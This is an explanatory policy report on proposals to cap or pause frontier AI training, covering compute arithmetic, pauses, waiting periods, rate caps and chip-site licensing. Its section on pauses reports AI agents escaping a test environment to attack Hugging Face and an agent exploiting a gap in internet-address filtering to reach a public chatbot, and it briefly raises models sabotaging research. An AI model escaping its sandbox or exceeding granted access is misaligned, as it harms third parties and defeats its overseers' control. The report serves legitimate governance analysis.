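# Limiting when and where frontier AI models may be trained

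## What a training run uses and what a cap can limit

AI companies train each of their strongest models on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Governments could in principle restrict when or where this training happens, much as they restrict fishing or night flights. Limits on time include pauses, compulsory waiting periods between models, speed limits and permitted hours. Limits on place include licensed sites, closed regions and national quotas of chips. Nearly all of these are only proposals, though at least one company has voluntarily delayed its own training.

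The proposals concern frontier models, which are those at or near the highest general capability reached at the time. Such a model consists mostly of weights, a huge collection of numbers that determine what it outputs, and a training run is the computation that produces or improves those weights. "Compute" means both the amount of calculation and the hardware that supplies it. The amount is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single piece of arithmetic. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second, so it measures the speed of calculation rather than the total amount.

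### From raw text to a working model

A run starts with pre-training. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and feeds them to the model, which predicts each next token. The software compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this for trillions of tokens. *Estimation*, the methods page of Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, gives a rule of thumb that training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight per token, two for the prediction and four for the correction. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, estimates that training Meta's Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion weights, took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. By Epoch's rule, that corresponds to about 16 trillion tokens.

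Reinforcement learning usually comes next. The model makes many attempts at a task, such as writing a proof or a computer program. A scorer grades them, and software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Pre-training still took most of the compute when Erben and colleagues wrote, but they noted that the Chinese company DeepSeek had spent roughly a fifth of the budget for its R1 model on the later stages, a shift they said they would probably not have anticipated a year earlier.

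Once the weights are final, the developer runs the model to answer questions or write code for customers. This is called inference, and it doesn't change the weights. Training and inference overlap, however, because the attempts in reinforcement learning also come from running the model. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal for tracking what AI companies do with their chips, counts those attempts as internal inference, along with safety evaluations and the company's own coding agents. A law that capped training but defined it carelessly could miss a good part of reinforcement learning.

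The same chips can do all three jobs. Dean and Larsen describe a hypothetical company that uses 66% of its compute to make its models more capable, and a slowed-down version that uses 20% for that work and 51% to serve customers. The percentages are illustrative, but the two versions could occupy the same buildings and draw similar amounts of power, so a regulator who wants to restrict only training needs to know what the chips are computing.

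Large training runs are conspicuous because of their size. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and in July 2024 xAI's site in Memphis became the first to reach 100,000, according to Erben and colleagues. Developers usually put the chips for one run in a single data centre because the chips have to exchange results continually and distance slows them down. Inference spreads more easily over smaller sites. Epoch AI estimates that each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, multiplying the chip's 700 watts by 1.82 for the server around it and by 1.08 for cooling and other losses. A hundred thousand chips therefore draw up to 138 megawatts and would use close to 300 gigawatt-hours over 90 days, which is hard to hide from a grid operator. But DeepSeek used only 2,048 chips for its V3 model, and a cluster of that size would draw less than 3 megawatts by the same calculation, so only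 the very largest runs are this visible.

### The arithmetic of a run

Four quantities fix the amount of compute that a run consumes:

**total compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds**

Peak FLOP/s is the speed the manufacturer lists for the chip, close to 10^15 for an H100 using a 16-bit number format. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the chips achieve in practice. It stays well below 100% because chips wait for data to arrive from memory and for earlier steps of the calculation to finish. Erben and colleagues give a range of 20% to 60% for language models, and Epoch AI gives 30% to 50% for large runs spread over many chips.

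A cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, has a combined peak of 10^20 FLOP/s and delivers 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s at 40% utilisation. Over ninety days, or 7,776,000 seconds, a training run on this cluster would use about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly eight times the figure for Llama 3.1. The total would be 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP at 30% utilisation and 3.9 × 10^26 at 50%. An inspector who knows only the number and type of chips and the dates of the run can therefore estimate the total within a factor of two. That is accurate enough for many purposes, but not for confirming that a developer just under a cap has stayed below it.

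Each kind of limit acts on a different part of this formula, and some act on none of it.

| Kind of limit | What it restricts | What the developer can still vary |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on a run's total | The product of all four terms, for one run | The number of runs, and the mix of chips and time |
| Rate cap | Chips × peak speed × utilisation | The duration |
| Operating window | The seconds available in each day or year | The number and speed of chips |
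| Pause | The seconds, which fall to zero for a period | Everything before and after the pause |
| Waiting period | The start date of the next step | All four terms of each run |
| Licensed site | The places where large groups of chips may train | The size and length of runs inside the site |
| Territorial quota | Chips × peak speed, summed over a country or region | Utilisation, duration, and chips held elsewhere |

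Because the formula is a product, a developer can offset a limit on one term by increasing another. If a rule allowed training for only twelve hours a day, the run in the example would need 180 calendar days, but with another 100,000 chips it would still finish in 90. A rate cap prevents this. Under a cap of 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, a run of 10^27 FLOP takes at least 289 days, however many chips the developer buys. Erben and colleagues report a belief among researchers that runs are unlikely ever to last longer than a year, since most of the largest took two to four months. If they are right, a rate cap also roughly caps total compute, here at about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP.

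A chip's speed also depends on the number format used. Halving the number of bits in each number typically doubles the operations per second, and Erben and colleagues found little difference in capability between models trained at different precisions on the same FLOP total. Switching to an 8-bit format would cut the 90-day run to 45 days on the same hardware, if utilisation stayed the same. A quota based on the number of chips would not account for this increase in speed, and one based on FLOP/s would have to specify the number format.

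The total also depends on which computation is counted. Erben and colleagues recommend counting the final run and leaving out abandoned experiments, even though these use significant compute. That is reasonable for a rule meant to identify large models, but it leaves a large gap in a rule meant to slow research, since a developer could keep every final run under the cap and use the rest of the year's chip time to find better methods.

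Increases in the number of chips have contributed most to the growth in training compute. Compute for notable models rose four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. Epoch AI attributed about 40% of that growth among the top ten models, and 48% among the top five, to the number of chips, and the rest to faster chips and longer runs. Limits on where models are trained can therefore have some effect, since site restrictions and quotas mostly govern where chips go and how many a developer can gather.

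All of these limits rest on four premises about compute, which Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) set out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*: frontier models need a great deal of it, and authorities can detect it, exclude people from it and count it. They can detect it because thousands of chips in one place take up space and power. They can exclude people from it because chips are physical objects, whereas anyone who obtains a dataset, an algorithm or a set of weights can copy it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* repeats these premises, and both papers add that supply is concentrated, with one company, TSMC of Taiwan, making about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. The first premise seems the most vulnerable, because better methods keep reducing the compute that a given capability requires. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation,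 an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) conceded that his own scheme for international oversight would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly or if developers learned to train across scattered sites. Counting compute is also difficult, because the industry has no standard method that works for every model design.

### Caps and reporting thresholds

A cap is a limit that a developer may not exceed. A reporting threshold is a level of compute above which a developer has extra duties, but training stays legal. The two are easy to confuse because both are usually stated in FLOP.

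The best-known threshold is in the European Union's AI Act. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. It can dispute the presumption by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models* reports that a significant number of providers worldwide already have models above the threshold.

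The run of 100,000 chips would pass 10^25 FLOP before the end of its third day and finish at 31 times that figure. Its developer would have to do a good deal of paperwork and testing for the Commission, but the threshold would not require it to stop training. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26, partly because the lower figure would capture more models than officials could usefully examine. Officials' limited capacity is a sensible reason to raise a threshold that directs their attention, but it would be a strange reason to relax a cap meant to prevent certain runs.

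A bill in the US Congress would halt training at the same threshold that triggers duties in the EU. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would permanently prohibit AI that outperforms people at most intellectual tasks, and would halt certain advanced models until a new federal department had safety rules in place. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*, reports that the halt would cover systems trained on more than 10^25 operations. Those responsible for a run of that size could face up to 20 years in prison. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reported that the bill was still in committee in November. Sanders intends to revive it when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI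 is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

### What is in force in late 2026

No jurisdiction appears to have a law in force that limits when or where frontier models may be trained. The United States, where several of the leading developers are based, has no comprehensive federal AI law, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey of frontier-AI requirements, describes federal policy as largely voluntary and notes that Congress has not passed the stricter bills.

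Some states have gone further, but their laws don't set when or where models may be trained. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will add yearly independent audits from 2028. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three laws as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

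A US export rule comes closest to a limit by place. The US once adopted chip quotas for whole countries and then dropped them, but on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on rented computing power, effective three days later. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. Run for 90 days at 40% utilisation, 760 such chips would perform about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the European threshold. The rule also adds licensing for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, which an expert discusses in the Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*. He and ChinaTalk both expect the rule's effect to depend on enforcement. The rule applies according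 to who gets the chips and in which country, and does not distinguish between training and inference. It does not currently cover data centres inside the United States.

American towns have also been restricting where data centres can be built. Landes counts about 33 restrictive measures on data centres that voters passed in the November elections, mostly over electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. These measures can keep a data centre out of a town regardless of what its owner planned to compute there, but they don't stop existing sites from training models.

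*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had delayed training, though no law required it to. In the essay itself, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed that future legislation include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", the process in which AI systems build their own successors with little or no human involvement. He offered this as an early outline for lawmakers, and he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

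## Limits in time

Four kinds of rules restrict training by time, and each forbids something different. Executives and newspapers tend to call any of them a slowdown or a speed limit.

| Kind of limit | What the developer may not do | From when to when | What the developer may still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Train at all, or train models above a stated level | From a start date until an end date, or until some condition holds | Sell existing models and, in most versions, train smaller ones |
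| Waiting period | Take one specified step with a new model, such as using it to build its successor | From the end of the model's training, for a fixed time | Work on the successor with people and older models |
| Rate cap | Compute faster than a set speed, or use more than a set amount in a month or year | All the time | Run for as long as it likes below that speed |
| Operating window | Train outside set hours, days or seasons | At the same times every day, week or year | Train with any number of chips inside the window |

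AI companies have voluntarily tried pauses and one short waiting period. Rate caps on training exist only as proposals, and operating windows have hardly been proposed at all.

### Pauses

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published the best-known call for a pause. Its open letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months. Under the proposal, laboratories could still train weaker systems and sell their existing ones. The letter also called for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no leading laboratory paused and no government forced one to. Elon Musk, who had signed, launched his own AI company, xAI, the same year.

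The six-month pause would have set the industry back by about one doubling of training compute, which was growing four- to five-fold a year for notable models. But the letter gave no way to tell before a training run whether the resulting model would be more powerful than GPT-4. A law would have needed such a test, most likely a training-compute threshold in FLOP.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the idea "made little sense back then" because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them for such dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are worth studying, and that spending an extra year or two on making them safe could greatly reduce the risk.

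That is a fair objection to a pause meant for laboratory research, but it overlooks the slower work of building institutions. Training inspectors, writing legal definitions and developing ways to measure compute don't require a dangerous model. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reports that more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in the summer of 2026, three years after the first one. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development.

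By then OpenAI had begun to pause on its own. In July 2026, agents it was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI disclosed on 18 August that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller runs continued. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company had also stopped some inference. Its strongest models could not work in research clusters on tasks that let them execute code or use tools with internet access until staff had assessed each workload.

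The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* reports that OpenAI suspended work on Astra, the model it suspected of having critical hacking ability, and gave no timetable for resuming it. The hold on the largest run lasted a few weeks. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), safety testers then told OpenAI they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway.

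A second, broader pause followed in late September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that it came hours after OpenAI disclosed unexpected behaviour by its agents on federal websites. OpenAI's explanation, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), concerned a different incident. On 20 September, an agent in a training run that was supposed to have no access to the live internet found a gap in the filtering of internet address lookups and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI abandoned that run for good and paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system further. It set no date for resuming, and told reporters that it expected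 to have to "hit pause" again.

The September incident also showed that deciding to stop a run does not ensure that it stops. Under the rules OpenAI announced in August, staff who receive an alert about a serious violation should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In September the automatic stop failed and staff were unsure whether to intervene, so the run continued for about two and a half hours after a human reviewer had acknowledged the alert. If a company with strong reasons to stop its own run can take that long, a regulator ordering a halt would need to know who can switch the run off and how.

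Anthropic postponed the start of pre-training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will extend the delay if its security is still not good enough by then, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*. No accident prompted the delay. The company says it used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety, security and compliance, and over 100 more employees are to follow, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

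Only the large run is delayed, however. Amodei acknowledges that smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time. A later start also doesn't make the run smaller, since in January Anthropic can use chips that arrive in the meantime. If training compute keeps growing four- to five-fold a year, a six-week delay makes a difference of about 17% to 20% in the size of the run.

None of these pauses is a cap, because each company could have ended its pause at any time without breaking a rule. OpenAI chose which runs to stop and judged for itself when its safeguards were adequate. Altman said in August that the whole field would have to coordinate on shared standards, but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning as rapid AI progress raises safety, alignment*.

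Outsiders also have trouble confirming that a pause happened. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pre-training begin. Its author still believes that Anthropic moved something. The company had already told investors in its October prospectus for a stock-market listing that it had delayed pre-training a new model "for more than a month", and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Anthropic has also begun giving outside evaluators access much like an employee's, so they could presumably check when a run started, although they couldn't make the company wait. The author therefore goes too far in claiming that no one else could ever audit the calendar.

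Competition discourages long voluntary pauses. 80,000 Hours argues that each week a company holds back, rivals can release a better model and win over its customers, investors and researchers. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed for looser requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic released new versions of two models on 9 November, during the delay. A company can more easily postpone a product that is months away than one it could sell today.

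A pause imposed by law would remove the company's discretion. The AI Futures Project suggests a temporary pause, lasting until rules are ready under which training could resume, as the first and simplest of its four options for the United States. It proposes to enforce the pause by requiring companies to use their chips only for inference for outside customers and leave any others idle. Auditors would not have to judge which training runs are dangerous, because any training would break the rule.

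Some progress would continue during the pause. Companies might generate training data in advance for use afterward, and engineers could still find ways to run existing models more cheaply. A company could also have an outside firm generate the data as a paying customer and then buy the data from that firm, or it could train on logs of its customers' conversations. The group would therefore forbid companies to buy AI-generated data from other firms or to train on what their customers produce.

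Amodei opposes industry-wide pauses, whether or not the law requires them. He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. The first is an argument against one country pausing alone, and is much weaker if rivals stop too. The third is the main point of dispute with people who want a halt, and he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that developers could not build the technology safely. The bill from Sanders and Casar would instead impose a halt until federal rules exist.

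### Waiting periods

Amodei's alternative would leave training legal but restrict what a company may do with the resulting model. For "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", nobody could use a new frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve the capabilities of future ones. A government agency could lengthen the period substantially. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the passage to be fair to Amodei, but mainly attacks the far shorter wait Anthropic has set itself. The proposed rule, which Amodei calls a speed limit, wouldn't restrict FLOP/s. A company could train as fast as its chips allow throughout the period, provided it didn't use the newest model in the research.

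Amodei wants to prevent a loop in which each model builds the next and people lose track of what is happening. AI has helped with AI research for years, writing code to filter data and speeding up mathematical operations on chips, so a ban on all such help would outlaw routine work. A waiting period lets a model do any of these tasks eventually but gives people time to examine it first, so no one has to decide which tasks are too dangerous to hand over. According to UA.News, Amodei compares the effect to that of control rods in a nuclear reactor and would allow narrow exceptions for safety and compliance work. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that in September he had also suggested an international limit on self-improvement, which he likened to the SALT treaties on nuclear missiles and thought barely achievable.

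Anthropic has adopted a much shorter version for itself. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Alignment, safety and security work is exempt, so the company's own staff have to decide whether a project qualifies. Amodei describes the rule as an experiment and says the period may grow.

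The AI Futures Project would make the interval longer and apply it to every model. Companies could use a model for AI research only if its training had finished some months earlier, and the project's best guess is nine. The effect depends on how often new models appear. If a developer finished one every four months, the 14-day rule would bar its newest model from capability research for about an eighth of the time before the next one arrived, and a 90-day rule would bar it for about three-quarters. Under the nine-month rule, researchers would always be working with a model two or three generations behind the newest.

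How much time such a rule gains is a separate matter, because research continues during the wait. Suppose that research normally goes *s* times as fast with the newest model as without it. During the wait it falls back to the slower pace, so the loss, measured in days of progress at the full pace, is:

**progress lost = length of the wait × (1 − 1/*s*)**

The Straits Times reported that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. With *s* equal to 2, a 14-day wait would set progress back seven days and a 90-day wait would set it back 45. The losses would be smaller at present, because older models would still speed up research during the wait. If the newest model ever made research ten times as fast, the same waits would set progress back about 13 and 81 days.

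Häggström, a critic who wants the companies to stop altogether, supposes that Anthropic will build six more generations of its Claude models before it loses the ability to stop the process. He multiplies six by the 14-day wait to get 84 days, which assumes that all progress stops during each wait. With a speed-up of two, the total would be 42 days, so his main complaint that Anthropic's fortnight gains very little time still holds. The complaint is much weaker against the law that Amodei proposes. A 90-day rule over the same six generations would gain 270 days with a speed-up of two, and about 16 months with a speed-up of ten. Häggström also faults Amodei for not adopting the longer period until competitors do the same.

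Others think even the longer period is too short. Common Dreams (2026) quotes Andrew Yoon, head of research at the non-profit CivAI, who called the proposed waiting periods "too fast" and said that nothing in Amodei's proposals would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The formula partly supports him. A fixed wait causes a delay of at most a fixed number of days, and if each generation is a larger step than the last, that delay matters less over time. Slowing progress would then depend mostly on the agency's power to lengthen the period.

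Unlike a compute limit, a waiting period burdens companies more as the danger it addresses grows. If AI contributes little to research, *s* stays close to 1 and the rule places almost no burden on companies. The AI Futures Project makes the same point about its nine-month version, and hopes that people who doubt that AI will soon accelerate its own development might therefore accept the rule. It adds that the public would probably get each model before the company's own researchers could use it, and so would have time to notice its faults, and that a model disposed to sabotage research or shape its successor to suit itself would get the opportunity later.

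To enforce the rule, an auditor would have to inspect in detail what a model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. This could be hard to decide if, for example, a new model fixed a fault in the software that schedules jobs on a cluster, because the fix would help with both the next training run and serving customers. The AI Futures Project thinks that auditors could learn to make this distinction with practice. It would like exceptions for testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop them if companies used them to disguise other AI research. Its simplest fallback is a rule without exceptions, which would be easier to check but would also prevent the best available model from being used for safety research.

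The group mentions one alternative to an age limit, which is to bar models of any age from being used in AI research if they score above a certain level on a capability index. The permitted capability would then rise only when the regulator raised that level, whereas under an age limit it rises automatically as models get older.

### Rate caps

A rate cap directly limits computing speed, so it sets a minimum duration for a run of any given size. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, both include speed limits among their proposals for preventing superintelligence. Aguirre suggests ceilings of 10^27 FLOP for training a model and 10^20 FLOP/s for running one.

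The second figure sounds restrictive, but it would not do much to slow training. A cluster that performs 10^20 operations every second reaches 10^26 after a million seconds, which is 11.6 days. The minimum time for other combinations follows by the same division:

| Speed allowed | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 FLOP/s | 116 days | 3.2 years | 32 years |
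| 10^19 FLOP/s | 11.6 days | 116 days | 3.2 years |
| 10^20 FLOP/s | 28 hours | 11.6 days | 116 days |

These times assume full use of the permitted speed. If the limit applied to the chips' listed peak speed instead, 10^20 FLOP/s would allow about 100,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, they would take 29 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. To keep a run of that size from finishing in under four months, the limit would have to be about 10^19 FLOP/s of actual computing.

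The minimum duration could help inspectors more than it hinders developers. A cap on a run's total compute is hard to enforce if a developer can exceed it in a few days. With speed limited to 10^19 FLOP/s, a developer would need almost four months to exceed a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP, and inspectors would have that long to find the illegal run. A speed limit is therefore most useful when combined with a limit on total compute.

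The period over which the rate is measured also matters. At 10^19 FLOP/s, a cluster can perform about 2.6 × 10^25 operations in a 30-day month. If the law set that amount as a monthly allowance without limiting speed, a developer with ten times the hardware could use it up in three days and spend the other 27 serving customers. Average progress over the year might be much the same, but inspectors' warning time would shrink from a month to three days, and a developer willing to break the law would already have enough hardware to exceed the allowance quickly.

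Regulators could also set the rate as a share of each company's compute. The AI Futures Project's second option would require companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose code and results they publish. That leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. The group expects some of the published safety research to also improve capabilities, and models this as another 5%.

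A company whose chips deliver 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s could use 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s under the 5% share, so a run of 10^26 FLOP would take 19 months even if the company did no other experiments. With the 20% for capability work that Dean and Larsen imagined for their slower company, the run would take just under five months. A company with ten times as many chips would finish it in 58 days under the same 5% rule. Shares are fair in that every company gives up the same proportion, and they let companies keep earning money from their hardware. But they restrain the industry only until it has bought enough new chips, and they favour the largest company from the start.

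The group also criticises a constant share for gaining most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak. It argues that the time would be worth more later, when mistakes are more dangerous and the models themselves can help with safety research. Its modelling suggests that the nine-month age rule does the opposite, with faster progress at low levels of capability and slower progress at high ones. If that is right, a regulator worried mainly about AI accelerating its own development should prefer the age rule. Compute shares seem better for a regulator who doubts that anyone can reliably identify which tasks count as AI research, though someone would still have to check that the company used the compute as it said it did.

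### Operating windows

No prominent safety proposal appears to set permitted hours for training, perhaps because developers could offset the limit by using more chips. An eight-hour daily window would stretch a 90-day run to 270 days, but three times as many chips would bring it back to 90. Training software saves the weights at regular intervals, so a run can stop each evening and resume the next day with little loss.

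Tripling the hardware is expensive, but the chips could still serve customers during the other 16 hours of the day. A company that already divides its chips between training and inference could move most of its training into the window and most of its inference out of it, and so might need few extra chips. A company that did need three times as many would be delayed for as long as it took to get them. At four- to five-fold growth a year, training compute triples in eight to ten months. After that, the frontier would advance as fast as before, but eight to ten months behind where it would otherwise have been. The window would slow growth for longer only if chips or electricity were in short supply.

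The closest thing to an operating window in practice comes from electricity grids. Many utilities offer cheaper power to large customers who agree to cut their use when demand peaks. Texas went further in 2025 with Senate Bill 6, which requires new users of 75 megawatts or more to be ready to cut their consumption during a grid emergency. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would exceed that threshold, but one the size of DeepSeek's would fall far below it.

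Rules that require data centres to draw less power from the grid in an emergency show that they can reduce their load on command, which would be useful to anyone designing a pause. But these rules hardly slow training. A cluster that shut down for 100 hours a year would lose about 1% of its time, or one day in a 90-day run. The grid operator also only needs the load to fall, so an owner can switch off inference and continue training, or run the whole site on its own generators until the emergency is over.

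Permitted hours might make more sense as a rule about supervision. A regulator could allow large runs only while qualified staff are on duty and able to stop them, just as some dangerous industrial work requires a second person to be present. Companies could comply by hiring night shifts, so the rule would not slow them much. It would not have prevented the long delay at OpenAI in September, when a reviewer had already seen the alert but the run continued because staff did not know whether they were supposed to stop it.

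## Limits to licensed sites

Inspectors can't check a pause or a rate cap without knowing where the chips are. Some proposals would therefore allow large groups of AI chips only at licensed sites, which an authority knows about and inspectors can enter and monitor. Keeping such a group anywhere else would break the rule, even with the chips switched off. The detailed versions come from research groups and academics.

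Limiting where chips may be kept makes a limit on training easier to enforce, because finding an undeclared cluster is enough to prove a violation. If a treaty banned training runs above a certain size but let owners keep chips anywhere, inspectors who found a suspicious cluster would still have to show what it had computed, perhaps months earlier and from records the owner controls. The largest sites are also few. On 4 August 2026, Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* listed 75 of them across North America, Europe and Asia.

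### How MIRI would consolidate the chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit, believes that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would lead to human extinction. Its staff have written the most detailed version of the site rule. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and supervise those above 10^22. Article V covers chip consolidation, in which governments would find every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents and bring it into a declared facility.

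To find clusters, officials would first require owners by law to report them. They would then compare the reports with several years of sales records from chip makers and server companies. Satellites can pick out a site of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents by its size, substations and heat. Unusual power use could point to others, and Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter to check that nobody has secretly turned it into a data centre.

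Small clusters are much harder to find. With their servers and cooling, sixteen H100s draw about 22 kilowatts, which would hardly stand out in an office building. Officials would have to rely on sales records, whistleblowers and undercover officers posing as buyers or sellers. They can't use sales records to trace smuggled chips, and Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

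Their timetable therefore starts with the largest clusters. The training times below assume 50% utilisation and an 8-bit number format, which roughly doubles an H100's speed.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | When authorities should have registered all clusters above this size |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 11.7 days | Day 10 |
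| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | Never |

From the 10,000-chip band down to the 16-chip band, each deadline falls at about the time when the smallest cluster in the band could finish a banned run. Larger clusters in the band could finish sooner. A hidden cluster of 900 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in 13 days, but authorities would have until day 100 to find it. The timetable also conflicts with Article V, which gives governments 120 days to deal with every covered cluster. Two years seems more realistic for the smallest clusters, since Scher and colleagues concede that finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult.

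Most chips would not have to move. A data centre with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could stay where it is, under the same owner, once inspectors had installed security and monitoring equipment. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 would go to larger facilities, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud computing customers already do. Governments could buy the chips or offer cheap electricity to owners who move them early. On the first day, staff would go to the major data centres to stop anyone from taking chips out.

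Each government would then give the coalition's technical body a register of the chips' location, type, number, connections and, where available, serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Moving registered chips would require 14 days' notice and the body's approval, and inspectors could watch the transfer. Broken chips would count as working until the body certified their destruction, because otherwise an owner could write off chips and repair them elsewhere.

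A government could still make inspection impractical by scattering its chips over hundreds of declared sites, so the technical body could order it to use fewer. The draft also suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. Scher and colleagues cite nuclear inspections as a precedent, since the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities. But chips are much easier to carry away than reactors, so the register has to track individual chips as well as buildings.

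Consolidation might eventually become unnecessary if chips could securely report their location and what they were computing, since owners could then keep them anywhere. Scher and colleagues expect that reporting systems able to withstand tampering by a capable government will take another two to five years to develop. Until then, they argue, the only alternative to consolidating the chips is destroying them.

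### Why sixteen chips

Anyone could keep up to 16 H100-equivalents in an unmonitored place. That many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would ever reach the limit. At 10^15 FLOP/s each and 50% utilisation, together they deliver:

**16 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 8 × 10^15 FLOP/s**

At that speed, 16 hidden chips would need about 14 days to perform 10^22 FLOP, the level at which supervision would begin, and about four years to reach 10^24, the level at which training would be banned. With an 8-bit format, the times fall to about a week and two years. Someone with that many hidden chips could therefore carry out a small run that should have had approval, but a prohibited run would take years.

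When MIRI's staff presented the proposal online, one reader objected that the limit was too low. The largest training runs at the time used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take 16 chips roughly 2,000 years. Since those runs had not caused a catastrophe, the reader saw no reason to forbid much smaller ones. Even if methods improved tenfold, about 64 chips would still take 50 years to produce a model as good as the best of that time. A co-author replied that they disagreed mostly because they started from different amounts of training compute. The reader used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, whereas the draft aims to prevent runs of 10^24 FLOP, which 64 chips could complete in a year.

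More efficient methods weaken the objection further. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. If that continued, the reader's tenfold allowance would last only about two years. After less than six years of such progress, 16 chips running for four years could match the capability of a 5 × 10^26 FLOP run that used today's methods. The MIRI draft would ban research into more efficient methods for this reason. Without that ban, the limit would have to fall to a single chip within about two and a half years to give the same protection.

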